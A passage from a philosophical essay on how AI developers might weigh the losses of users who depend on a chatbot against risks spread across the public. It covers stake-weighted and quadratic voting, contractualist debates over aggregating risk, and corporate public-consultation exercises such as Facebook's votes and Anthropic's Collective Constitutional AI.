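The invented company described earlier had 200,000 dependent users among 200 million users, or 0.1%. If all the others would gain slightly from the old model's withdrawal, the dependent users can win only if they have, on average, more than 999 times as much at stake. If the others would gain only slightly faster replies, losing something one's daily life relies on could well matter a thousand times as much. This is much harder to believe if the others would gain something they would notice.

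The calculation is different when the other side is a large group whose members each face a small risk. To outweigh the five billion people whom criminals might defraud, the dependent users need an average stake about 25,000 times as large. Each of the five billion has a one in 100,000 chance of losing their savings, so 25,000 times their stake is a quarter of the full loss. The dependent users therefore win if losing the model is more than a quarter as bad for them as losing one's savings. If the chance of fraud were one in 10,000, losing the model would have to be more than two and a half times as bad.

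The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that a developer can only estimate roughly. The calculation also assumes that it is right to add up small risks to many people and compare the total with heavy losses to a few, which some moral philosophers deny.

### Quadratic voting

Stake-weighted voting needs someone to assess everyone's interests. Under quadratic voting, which Posner and Weyl recommend for democratic politics, voters show how much they care by how many votes they buy. Each voter can buy as many votes as she likes for or against a proposal, but v votes cost v², so each additional vote costs more than the last. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

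Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, show why a voter should pay v² for v votes. Let U be how much she values getting her way, and q the chance that one more vote would change the result. An extra vote is then worth qU to her. Once she has v votes, buying slightly more costs 2v per vote, the rate at which v² rises. She stops buying when 2v = qU, so she casts qU/2 votes. If all voters have the same estimate of q, each person's votes are proportional to how much they value the outcome, and the side that values it more in total wins.

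Other pricing rules don't preserve this proportionality. If the price barely rises with each additional vote, the voter who cares most buys far more votes than anyone else and effectively decides the result. If the price rises extremely steeply, everyone buys one vote and the system becomes majority rule again.

In the original scheme, voters pay for votes with money, which the organisers share out among them. *Impartiality and Democracy* describes two common objections to markets in votes, that they further disadvantage the poor and that selling one's vote is wrong in itself. Posner and Weyl answer that the taboo on vote buying reflects the harm money does under ordinary majority rule, and that the same reasoning doesn't apply to quadratic voting. But the worry about inequality is hard to dismiss, because a rich person will usually pay more than a poor person for the same benefit. A simpler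 solution is to give everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on votes. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this version by requiring that the squares of a person's votes add up to no more than a fixed budget.

Equal budgets limit what a tiny minority can do. With 100 credits, nobody can cast more than 10 votes on an issue, since 10 votes require 10² = 100 credits. The 200,000 dependent users could cast two million votes between them. If each of the other 199.8 million users spent a single credit against them, the dependent users would lose by about a hundred to one. Each dependent user would need 999 votes just to tie, which would require 998,001 credits. A minority that casts ten votes each against a majority that casts one each wins only if it makes up more than one eleventh of the voters. A passionate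 15% could therefore win, but a passionate 0.1% would lose unless nearly everyone else abstained.

Equal budgets also mean that the votes measure each person's own priorities, but not whether one person cares more than another overall. Casella and Sanchez describe a simple model in which a voter divides her budget between several proposals and does best by voting in proportion to how much she values each one, scaled to use up the budget. If she has one credit, can buy fractions of a vote and values two proposals at 3 and 4, she casts 0.6 and 0.8 votes. Someone with the same budget who values them at 300 and 400 casts the same votes.

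It also requires people to vote on several decisions. If a developer asked its users a single yes-or-no question, their unused credits would be worthless, so everyone with a preference would cast all ten votes and the result would match majority rule. Casella's own proposal, storable votes, has the same limitation. In its simplest form, it gives people one ordinary vote on each proposal and a bonus vote to add to whichever they choose. Researchers have tried both systems on real voters, but these limits follow from arithmetic, so no trial result could remove them.

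Even a perfect version would measure intensity, not stake, so the retired man would cast no votes about the chatbot.

### Who measures the stakes, and who exaggerates them

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the measure of stakes should come from a theory of social justice, which has to compare people's situations anyway. But people disagree about justice, so they would also disagree about the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that their principle is a guide, not a ready-made method. Some rough applications are familiar, such as letting a town's residents decide its affairs, with residence as the sign of a stake.

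A developer has no equally good sign of who depends on its chatbot. Its records show how much people use the product, but some heavy users could easily switch while some light users couldn't. The developer also has an interest in who counts as dependent, and it can create dependence. If larger stakes earned more votes, a company that made its chatbot harder to give up would also create voters with a strong reason to defend it. Those users' losses would still be real, but it seems fairer to make the company compensate for them, for instance by supporting users through the change, than to make strangers accept more risk.

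People who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate them. Economists have designed taxes that make honesty the best strategy by charging people according to how much their statements change the result. Casella and Sanchez note that these schemes have problems with collusion and bankruptcy. Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration more simply, because credits spent on one issue aren't available for another.

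Quadratic voting is open to collusion, which Georgescu and colleagues consider its most worrying weakness. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each need only ten credits altogether. A group can therefore save credits by spreading its votes among its members. Users who already organize in online forums would find this easy, and a person with several accounts could do it alone.

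### Equal votes and equal status

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends equal votes for a reason that doesn't depend on their results. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that a democratic assembly realizes public equality by giving each person an equal say. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) explains that, in his view, justice requires society to advance everyone's interests equally, but people have limited understanding and disagree about what that involves. They therefore need a kind of equality that everyone can see, which equal votes provide. Under a weighted system, someone with a small vote would have to trust whoever calculated the weights.

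Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that Christiano's concern for equal consideration supports their principle. They argue that when stakes are very unequal, equal votes let small interests override large ones, which disrespects the people with the most to lose. This is persuasive when the difference in stakes is obvious to everyone, as it is for Lagerspetz's thousand people.

When the difference in stakes is disputed, however, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own reasoning counts against them. They refuse to give competent adults more votes for better moral judgment, because there is no publicly acceptable way to measure it and a low ranking would hurt people's standing. The public would have similar difficulty accepting measurements of how much each person has at stake in a chatbot, although telling someone that he has little at stake is much less insulting than telling him that his judgment is poor.

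*Having Enough of a Say* (2025) points out that one person, one vote can be justified without a principle of political equality. A practical argument for giving votes equal weight is that equal weights are harder to rig than weights someone has to estimate.

### Minorities that keep losing

Equal votes seem least fair when the same people lose every time. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters regularly vote on white supremacy. Each group votes as a bloc, so the black voters always lose despite having equal votes.

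Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that members of a persistent minority have less power than members of the majority, and not merely worse luck. A member of the majority has the "power of numbers" because the people around her are disposed to vote as she does. Democratic equality may therefore require formally unequal procedures, such as a federal system that gives a regional minority more power than its numbers would.

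Ingham and Kolodny agree that the minority has a serious complaint, but they doubt that it concerns individual power. If one white voter changed his vote, the others would still vote as before, so he has almost no more influence than a black voter. He would have more only if we assumed that whatever changed his mind had also changed theirs. Ingham and Kolodny compare this assumption to crediting a man with power over the weather because he prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it.

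Ingham and Kolodny also argue that Abizadeh's reasoning would require compensating too many groups. Libertarians and Bolsheviks may lose every vote too, but Abizadeh doesn't want to give them extra power, so he defines persistent minorities by their place in social structures such as language, race and class. Ingham and Kolodny find no good reason to treat these minorities differently from other groups that always lose. They seem right about individual power, but the black voters can still object that the policy oppresses them, which would be wrong even if these voters sometimes won.

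Stojanović (2026) argues in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution* that simple majority rule can solve the problem if referendums are frequent. People have several identities, so across a wide range of questions no group will be in the minority every time. This may well reduce the resentment of permanent losers, but it doesn't solve Dahl's problem. Posner and Weyl describe projects that give two people 100 each and take 300 from a third. A majority approves every project, but if the three people take turns losing, each is 100 worse off after three rounds.

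Dependent users are probably not a persistent minority in Abizadeh's sense, since relying on a chatbot doesn't determine how people vote on other matters. Some may belong to such a minority for another reason, such as a disability. Dependent users could still lose every vote on whether to retire an old model, because companies tend to retire models after most users have moved on.

### Protection without extra votes

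Extra votes do little to protect a group that makes up 0.1% of the population unless each member's vote is given enormous weight. Vetoes, rights, reserved seats and a duty to give reasons can protect a group of any size, though in different ways.

**Vetoes.** A veto lets a group block a decision however many people support it. This suits decisions that concern only that group. But if dependent users could veto a model's withdrawal, they could leave strangers exposed to fraud. Posner and Weyl complain that existing protections give minorities either too little power or too much, because none adjusts power to the size of the minority's interests. Supermajority rules, which work as a veto for any large enough minority, also favour whatever already exists. If releasing or withdrawing a model required a two-thirds vote, the rule would help dependent users keep a model already released, but it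 would help potential fraud victims stop the same model before its release.

**Rights.** A right can protect people without giving them control of the whole decision. For example, a right to six months' notice and a copy of their past conversations would reduce dependent users' losses without requiring the company to keep the old model indefinitely. Even strong supporters of majority rule accept some such limits. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) objects to institutions that let partisan minorities thwart electoral majorities, but accepts those that protect rights and the democratic process. Christiano derives basic liberal rights from public equality, the same principle he uses to support equal votes. A right to notice from a chatbot company is hardly a basic liberty, though, so a legislature would probably have to create it. Potential fraud victims also have rights, and if these conflict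 with users' rights, someone still has to weigh them.

**Reserved seats.** Dependent users could have two of the twenty seats on a panel that decides when to retire models. That would be a hundred times their share of all users, but the other members could still outvote them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that on a four-member panel, a member with one vote can never change the result if the other three have two votes each. A seat is valuable mainly as a chance to persuade the other members, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider it legitimate to gain extra influence by giving others good reasons. People exposed to a diffuse risk would need seats as well.

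**A duty to give reasons.** The company could be required to publish which losses it considered, how it compared them and why it rejected each objection. This could help even a single person whose situation nobody had thought of, and it doesn't require agreement on how to weight votes. But a company can explain itself and then do what it had always planned. The duty is much stronger if a court or regulator can reject the explanation and make the company decide again.

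Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it naive to justify a firm's authority over its workers by their freedom to quit, because workers usually lose so much by quitting. They accept that leaving can be a real form of power, as when customers switch between products in a competitive market. But if a company says its users need no say because they can leave, dependent users are in a similar position to workers, since leaving means bearing the loss they want to avoid.

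## The ethics of weighing a few heavy losses against risks spread over many

The earlier calculation of voting weights compared 200,000 dependent users with five billion potential fraud victims. That comparison makes sense only if small risks to many people add up to something large. Utilitarians think they do, so they believe that enough small losses can outweigh any heavy one.

T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, gave the best-known counterexample in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station, and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. If enough people are watching, utilitarianism implies that his colleagues should leave him there until the match ends. Most people think no audience could be large enough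 to justify this.

### Whether small losses add up

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. In 1998 he let people object only on their own behalf, and he compared their objections one pair at a time. Each viewer's objection is weaker than Jones's, so Jones's prevails however many viewers there are. Many contractualists defend this by pointing out that nobody suffers the combined harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, cites C. S. Lewis's example of two people in a room who both have toothache, where nobody feels a pain twice as bad as one toothache.

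Comparing people's losses in pairs gives strange results when the losses are nearly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice, based on Derek Parfit's work, between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for one day less. The single sufferer has the strongest complaint, so a strict comparison of pairs would spare that person and let the million suffer.

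In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier ban on summing a mistake. He holds that anyone who rejects a principle must consider everyone who would lose as a result, and that those people's reasons add up for the person rejecting it, just as a father has more reason to go home early if both his wife and his daughter want him there than if only one does. Scanlon still denies that many small complaints can combine into a ground for rejecting a principle, because no single person has the combined complaint. He admits that he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

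The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed a middle view. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments: that saving a large number of people from being permanently bedridden matters more than saving one life, and that saving one life matters more than sparing any number of people a very minor harm. His principle works as follows, according to Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017):

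1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the help would benefit the person, and the worse off the person would be without it.
3. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
4. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, draws on Voorhoeve's reasoning for a test of which claims count. A smaller loss can count against a larger one only if a person may refuse to bear the smaller loss to save someone else from the larger. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never count against a death. But a person may refuse to become bedridden for life to save a stranger from death, so that loss does count.

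Whether a dependent user's claim to keep a chatbot could be weighed against another person's life depends on how much she would lose without it. She could hardly justify refusing to give up a merely pleasant habit to save a life, but her refusal is easier to defend if she can't work or look after herself without the chatbot.

Mann (2026) defends the middle view as a way to make ordinary intuitions coherent, but the view can produce judgments that form a cycle. Enough lost legs may outweigh one death, and enough lost fingers may outweigh those legs, yet no number of lost fingers outweighs the death. Someone choosing among all three can't satisfy all of these judgments. The utilitarian sum avoids such cycles, but it means leaving Jones under the transmitter.

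### Judging prospects or outcomes

Jones's pain is certain, but most AI harms are matters of chance, so comparing complaints requires deciding how strong a complaint about a risk is. On an ex ante view, we judge each person's complaint by their prospects beforehand, so someone facing a 1% chance of death has a complaint one hundredth as strong as someone facing certain death. On an ex post view, we count the complaints of the people who will in fact suffer losses, whoever they turn out to be.

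Johann Frick defended an ex ante view in a 2015 paper on social risk. Rüger gives an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg. The second gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none. The third fully protects 999,000 children but will certainly fail for the other 1,000, whom the doctors can already name.

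On an ex post view, the doctors should choose the first vaccine, because some children will almost certainly die under the other two, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick chooses the second. Suppose that Ann's life is worth 10 to her in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she dies. The second vaccine gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, which is more than 8, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. If Ann dies, the doctors can still tell her parents that they chose what was best for her on the evidence they had. They couldn't say this to the parents of the 1,000 named children if they had chosen the third vaccine.

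Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. In his counterexample, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes a bystander choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass or at the other 25. The first option will kill the hostage inside. The second will disfigure the other 25 hostages, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, the bystander should then let one hostage die to spare the others a much smaller harm, only because nobody knows who she is.

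Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes reducing complaints to reflect objective chance but not ignorance. This could matter for fraud. If criminals have already drawn up a list of targets, the people on it are in real danger, and a company's ignorance of their names shouldn't weaken their complaints.

An example by Sophia Reibetanz, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to the case of dependent users. A hundred people work in a field with an unexploded mine. Only Z can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. If Z doesn't, the mine will seriously injure one worker, which is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each worker has only a 1% chance of being that person, so on an ex ante view Z has a complaint ten times as strong as any worker's and may refuse. But if Z refuses, someone is certain to suffer a much worse harm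 than Z would have. A dependent user is in Z's position, and people exposed to a diffuse risk are in the position of the workers.

Frick accepts that his view has limits. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than reduce 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%, although the second option would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the average rises to 20 lives, and Frick thinks that contractualism must then be supplemented by other principles, such as concern for the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory adds little if it relies on its rival's principles whenever its own give the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly finds that ex ante contractualism fits many intuitions about preventive medicine but may not fit them all.

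Ex post views have the opposite problem, which is that they prohibit too much. Millions of people benefit from driving, but over the years it is virtually certain to kill some careful pedestrians. If their complaints count in full, nobody may drive. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks. Some ex post views try to avoid this by giving a death less weight the less likely it is that anyone will die. That helps with a single flight, but not with driving, which is so common that some deaths are nearly certain.

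Fried's objection is a serious problem for any attempt to avoid summing altogether. Still, when a company is making the decision, an ex post view has one advantage in that it makes the company treat predictable deaths as deaths, even though each victim faced only a small risk.

### Two kinds of diffuse risk

Discussions of AI often treat very different dangers as one diffuse risk. Suppose an AI system exposes 800 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death over the next year, and that each person's risk is independent of the others'. This could happen if criminals or unstable people misuse the system in many unrelated incidents. About 800 people will die, and the number is very unlikely to be below 700 or above 900.

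Suppose instead that the system has a 1% chance of killing everyone at once. Each of the world's eight billion people has a risk 10,000 times as large as in the first case. The average number of deaths is 80 million, but the actual number will be either zero or eight billion.

In a third case, which is easy to confuse with these two, the 800 million people share a single one-in-a-million risk of all dying together. The average is again 800 deaths, but the chance that nobody dies is 99.9999%.

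To compare these dangers with the loss of a chatbot, suppose a developer can remove the risk only by withdrawing a system that 200,000 people depend on, and that losing it is as bad for each of them as a one in 1,000 risk of death. Their losses add up to the equivalent of 200 deaths.

| View | Independent risk, one in a million | Shared risk, one in a million | Shared risk, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
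| Utilitarian sum | Withdraw: 800 deaths against 200 | Withdraw, for the same reason | Withdraw: 80 million deaths against 200 |
| Ex ante, comparing complaints | Keep: the users' complaints are 1,000 times as strong | Keep, for the same reason | Withdraw: everyone's risk is ten times the users' loss |
| Ex post, comparing complaints | Withdraw: hundreds of people will die | Keep: almost certainly nobody will die | Withdraw: the discounted complaints are still stronger |

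The middle view gives the same answers as comparing complaints does. In its ex ante version, a one-in-a-million risk is probably too small to count against a loss 1,000 times as large. In its ex post version, the deaths in the first case outweigh the users' losses whether or not those losses count.

The views disagree most about the independent risk, where the utilitarian answer also depends on the numbers. If losing the system were as bad for each user as a 0.4% risk of death, the users' combined losses would equal 800 deaths, and the two sides would be equal. The views agree about the 1% shared risk, and the dependent users have reason to agree too, because the catastrophe would also kill them. Each would accept a loss as bad as a 0.1% risk of death to escape a 1% risk.

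This gives some support to Altman's distinction between bounded and catastrophic risks, but the support depends on the probability, because a person who refuses to add up complaints will ignore a shared risk if it is small enough. Curran shows this with a philanthropist who can either save ten patients from certain death or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, which the research would halve, saving 50 lives on average. Curran argues that a philanthropist who is sceptical about summing would save the patients whether thinking ex ante or ex post. Ex ante, the research raises each citizen's chance of survival by only five in ten million, and ex post, there will almost certainly be nobody whom it would have saved. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies contractualism to charitable giving and favours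 the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, over reducing existential risk.

Curran doesn't treat this as a simple refutation of concern about catastrophes. A reader could equally conclude that it is a mistake to refuse to add up risks across people, and she suggests that perhaps no theory can fit both intuitions.

Her example also fits AI developers poorly. The philanthropist fails to reduce a danger that others created, while a developer creates one. Most people who reject summing think imposing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. A developer also makes many decisions. If 10,000 separate releases each carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, the total risk would be about 1%. Contractualists assess principles, including the general effects of living under them, so a developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a large risk by dividing it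 among releases.

### Dependence that the product created

So far the users' loss has counted in full, although the company's own product made them dependent. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people form them by adjusting to their circumstances. Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A man who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a year may prefer it to human company partly because he has stopped seeing anyone.

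His preference is then weaker evidence of what is good for him. If he would be glad in two years to have lost the chatbot, his stake in keeping it is smaller than he thinks. But the first few months without it may be miserable, and outsiders can be too quick to dismiss a preference as adaptive. A disabled woman may rely on a chatbot because she can't get human help. She has adapted to bad circumstances, but withdrawing the chatbot would make them worse. It seems more useful to ask what each user would have without the chatbot than where the preference came from.

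Users might also bear some responsibility for becoming dependent. Scanlon discusses a city that must remove hazardous waste, even though the removal will release chemicals dangerous to anyone nearby. Officials put up barriers and warn residents to stay indoors, but one curious resident climbs over to look and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks she must bear the harm herself because the officials gave her a good enough opportunity to avoid it. He doesn't think she forfeited her rights by behaving recklessly.

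By this standard, a company would owe its users less if it warned them about dependence and made it easy to leave, and more if it designed its chatbot to encourage attachment, which is the reverse of putting up barriers. In either case, the obligation falls on the company, not on the strangers its product puts at risk.

### Promises and reliance

A company can strengthen its users' claims by inviting them to rely on a product. Scanlon returns to the transmitter room in his 2025 paper to consider such claims. The television company led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it or planned their day around it, so they have a claim to more than their enjoyment. Even so, Scanlon thinks that Jones's pain clearly justifies breaking the assurance. The company's obligation lapses in these circumstances, so there is nothing to add up, however large the audience. The obligation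 still holds for routine maintenance, which the company should schedule for a time when few people are watching.

If an AI company has promised six months' notice before withdrawing a model, saving money on computing power is a poor reason to break the promise. A serious danger to other people may be a good enough reason, however many subscribers received the promise. The comparison is imperfect, both because some dependent users would lose much more than Scanlon's viewers, who miss part of a football match, and because Jones is certainly suffering, while the people exposed to a diffuse risk may never be harmed.

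### Keeping the product or leaving it safely

Dependent users could be claiming that the company should keep the product or that it should withdraw it humanely. The second claim is much easier to satisfy. Besides the notice and copies of conversations discussed earlier, a humane withdrawal might include help moving to another system and, for people in distress, contact with a human being. Someone with an adaptive preference can have a weak claim to keep a chatbot but a strong claim to have it withdrawn gradually, just as people taking some medicines can.

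If a product is dangerous, giving users notice before withdrawing it prolongs the danger. If an AI system causes 800 deaths a year, about 67 people would die during a month's notice. On a utilitarian count, the month is justified only if it removes at least a third of the users' total loss, which was equivalent to 200 deaths. Six months' notice would lead to 400 deaths, twice the users' entire loss. The company could reduce these deaths by closing the system to new users and monitoring those who remain, since most of the danger may come from people who don't depend on it. If the system instead poses a 1% risk of killing everyone, a delay is much harder to defend, unless most of the danger comes later and the company can remove it before then.

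### Who can consent to a risk

People can usually accept risks for themselves. A parent can also accept a vaccine's small risk for a child, because the child benefits, but has no authority to do so for a neighbour's child. Similarly, users who agree to a chatbot's terms of service can accept the risk that it may mislead them, but they can't accept for a stranger the risk that it may help someone defraud him.

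Requiring actual consent from everyone at risk would be too strict, since one refusal could stop all driving. Contractualists ask instead whether anyone could reasonably refuse. Driving seems to pass this test easily because nearly everyone benefits from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the harder case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path. Debris from an aeroplane could kill him, but he gains nothing from air travel. A contractualist might reply that Jeb benefits from a wider principle that lets people live as they choose, even if their choices impose small risks on others. This reply is plausible for very small risks, but much less so for a 1% chance of death, which would leave Jeb little security in which to live as he chooses.

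Scanlon gives a further reason why one person's acceptance doesn't settle the matter for others. He imagines a principle that lets people demand an organ from someone who needs it less. One person might reasonably accept this, giving up secure possession of her own organs for a better chance of receiving one, while another might reasonably refuse. Even if the exchange would be sensible for the first person, imposing it on everyone would take away a choice that others have good reason to make for themselves.

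AI presents the same problem on a larger scale. A dying patient might reasonably accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical research, and a healthy 20-year-old might reasonably refuse. They can't each have their way, because the risk would fall on both of them. Whatever the decision, some people will live with a choice they had good reason to reject. That is a reason to use a procedure both could accept rather than let a company choose for them.

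Agreement to a general policy also has limits. Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, compares two policies for ambulances. Under the first, ambulances may speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Under the second, drivers must not brake for a pedestrian they can see if braking would cost the lives of the five patients inside. Many people accept the first and reject the second. Likewise, a public that accepted some risk of AI fraud would not, by doing so, allow a company to ignore a particular victim it could see and warn.

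### What compensation can do

Compensation can make it easier to justify a risk to people who gain nothing from it. In the earlier fraud example, keeping an old chatbot for a year would cost 50,000 people their savings. If each lost $10,000, repaying them would cost $500 million. That is $2,500 for each of the 200,000 dependent users, or $50 for each of the company's ten million subscribers. If neither the company nor its customers would pay this, they probably value the chatbot at less than the cost of the harm it does, although some dependent users may be unable to afford the payment.

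*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't show that the victims of useful but risky practices deserve reasonable compensation. If the risk was justified to a person beforehand, it is unclear how later bad luck could give him a new complaint. An ex post view avoids this problem because it starts from the victim's actual loss.

Compensation works best when the loss is financial and the victims can prove what caused it. Many people who receive a convincing fraudulent message will never know whether an AI model wrote it, so a fund that pays only on proof wouldn't compensate them. A company can pay the family of someone who has died, but can't restore the life. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to make or receive a payment, so a developer can't offer people compensation for accepting that risk.

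## What developers' own public consultations did

Social media companies asked the public to judge their policies before AI developers did. In 2009, Facebook let its users vote on its terms of use and privacy rules, and promised to follow the result if more than 30% of active users took part. In their own consultations, AI developers typically collect opinions from about a thousand people without committing to follow them.

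### Facebook's three votes

Facebook offered the vote after users protested new terms that seemed to give it permanent rights to their photos and posts. Voters chose between two complete sets of documents, so they could not accept or reject individual clauses.

| Vote | Voters | Result | What Facebook adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | About 75% for the new terms | The new terms |
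| June 2012 | 342,632 | 87% for the old terms | The new terms |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88% for the old terms | The new terms |

Turnout in Facebook's governance votes never came close to the 30% needed for a binding result. It was 0.32% in 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), and fell below 0.1% in 2012, when Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* put the number of users at more than 900 million. A binding result in December 2012 would have required about 300 million voters, roughly 450 times as many as took part.

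In 2009 Facebook waived the threshold and adopted the terms it had proposed, which voters had backed. In 2012 voters twice rejected its proposals by more than six to one, and both times Facebook applied the threshold. This broke no promise, because Facebook had published the rule in advance, but a company gives up little power if it enforces a threshold only when it loses. Facebook had also said in 2009 that it would consider lowering the threshold, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported, but it was still 30% three years later.

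In December 2012, Facebook users voted on proposals that included ending the user voting system. More than 20,000 user comments had triggered the ballot, which became the last one, according to The Daily Dot. ABC News reported in *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) that 589,141 users voted for the old documents, which preserved the voting system, and 79,731 for the new ones, but users still lost the right to vote.

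The 668,872 voters were volunteers, and people who read a notice about terms of service and act on it are unusual, so the vote doesn't show that 88% of Facebook's users shared the majority's view. A random sample of 1,000 users would have given a better picture of opinion. But Facebook had no better grounds for its interpretation of the users who didn't vote. Under its rule, ignoring the ballot had the same effect as voting for the company. People without accounts had no vote, though many of them appeared in their friends' photos.

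Schrage (2012), then a Facebook vice president, wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* that users' comments and talks with regulators had led to changes in the drafts, including clearer language on sharing data with affiliated companies. The comments therefore seem to have achieved more than the ballot. Schrage had a reason to praise comments, since he was defending a switch to them from votes, but his account is plausible because a comment can identify a bad sentence, which a vote on two long documents can't do.

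ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes a group of researchers who in 2009 called the voting scheme "democracy theatre", designed to use the appearance of user involvement "to ward off future criticism".

### Small samples replace mass votes

AI developers avoided the turnout problem by recruiting participants instead of waiting for volunteers. In May 2023 OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each in a program called Democratic Inputs to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI suggested questions, such as how a chatbot should present disputed views, and the winning teams chose their own methods and participants. One team built up rules from individual cases, as courts do, and another used AI to draft statements that people with different opinions could all accept. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding,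 at least for now.

The grants produced methods more than decisions. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that some teams had seen opinions change from day to day, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. The second finding is a problem for nearly every such consultation, because recruiting online is the cheap way to find a thousand people. OpenAI then set up a team called Collective Alignment to continue the work.

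Also in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, ran an exercise on AI risks with OpenAI. About 1,000 people, selected to resemble the American population, repeatedly chose which of two statements about making AI safe mattered more to them. They could also add statements for others to compare, which gave them some control over the agenda. OpenAI took the resulting ranking only as advice. People in other countries had no part in the exercise, even though many of the risks would cross borders.

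Anthropic went further in an experiment with the same nonprofit, published in October 2023 as *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Researchers removed proposals that were hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, merged similar ones, and wrote a public constitution from those with broad support across both opinion groups that had emerged.

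About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. This is good evidence that a company can train a model on outsiders' rules without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence about what the public wants, because Anthropic had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, who have as much at stake in AI fraud as anyone else.

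Anthropic did not release the public's model as a product. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. That is a small result for a thousand people's work, but the principle can at least be traced from a participant's statement to a product that millions of people used.

Meta's Community Forums, run with help from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gave people more time to think. Participants read balanced briefing material, discussed it online in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. In the first large forum, in December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Another, in October 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted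 chatbots that seem human and that draw on past conversations, provided users know about it.

The forums were better than a survey at finding out what people think after hearing arguments. But Meta chose the topics and decided what to do with the answers. Whether a chatbot should tell users that it remembers them is a real question, but it doesn't challenge Meta's decision to build such chatbots.

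### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's Collective Alignment team published the most detailed of these exercises in August 2025. It recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and had been born in more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI described the group as diverse in age, education and use of AI, but acknowledged that the English requirement and other criteria had biased the selection.

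Random sampling would not have fixed every problem. If OpenAI had drawn 1,000 people at random from the users of the invented company described earlier, where 0.1% of users depend on an old model, the sample would have included one dependent user on average, with a 37% chance of including none. A company can learn what most people prefer from a general sample, but it learns almost nothing about a small group with a great deal to lose, so it has to look for those people separately.

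Participants, who never saw the Model Spec, each reviewed five to 20 prompts (requests a user might type) and ranked four possible answers to each. Researchers generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants also explained their rankings, scored a list of criteria for a good answer and added their own. OpenAI later released these criteria as data on how strongly people care about them.

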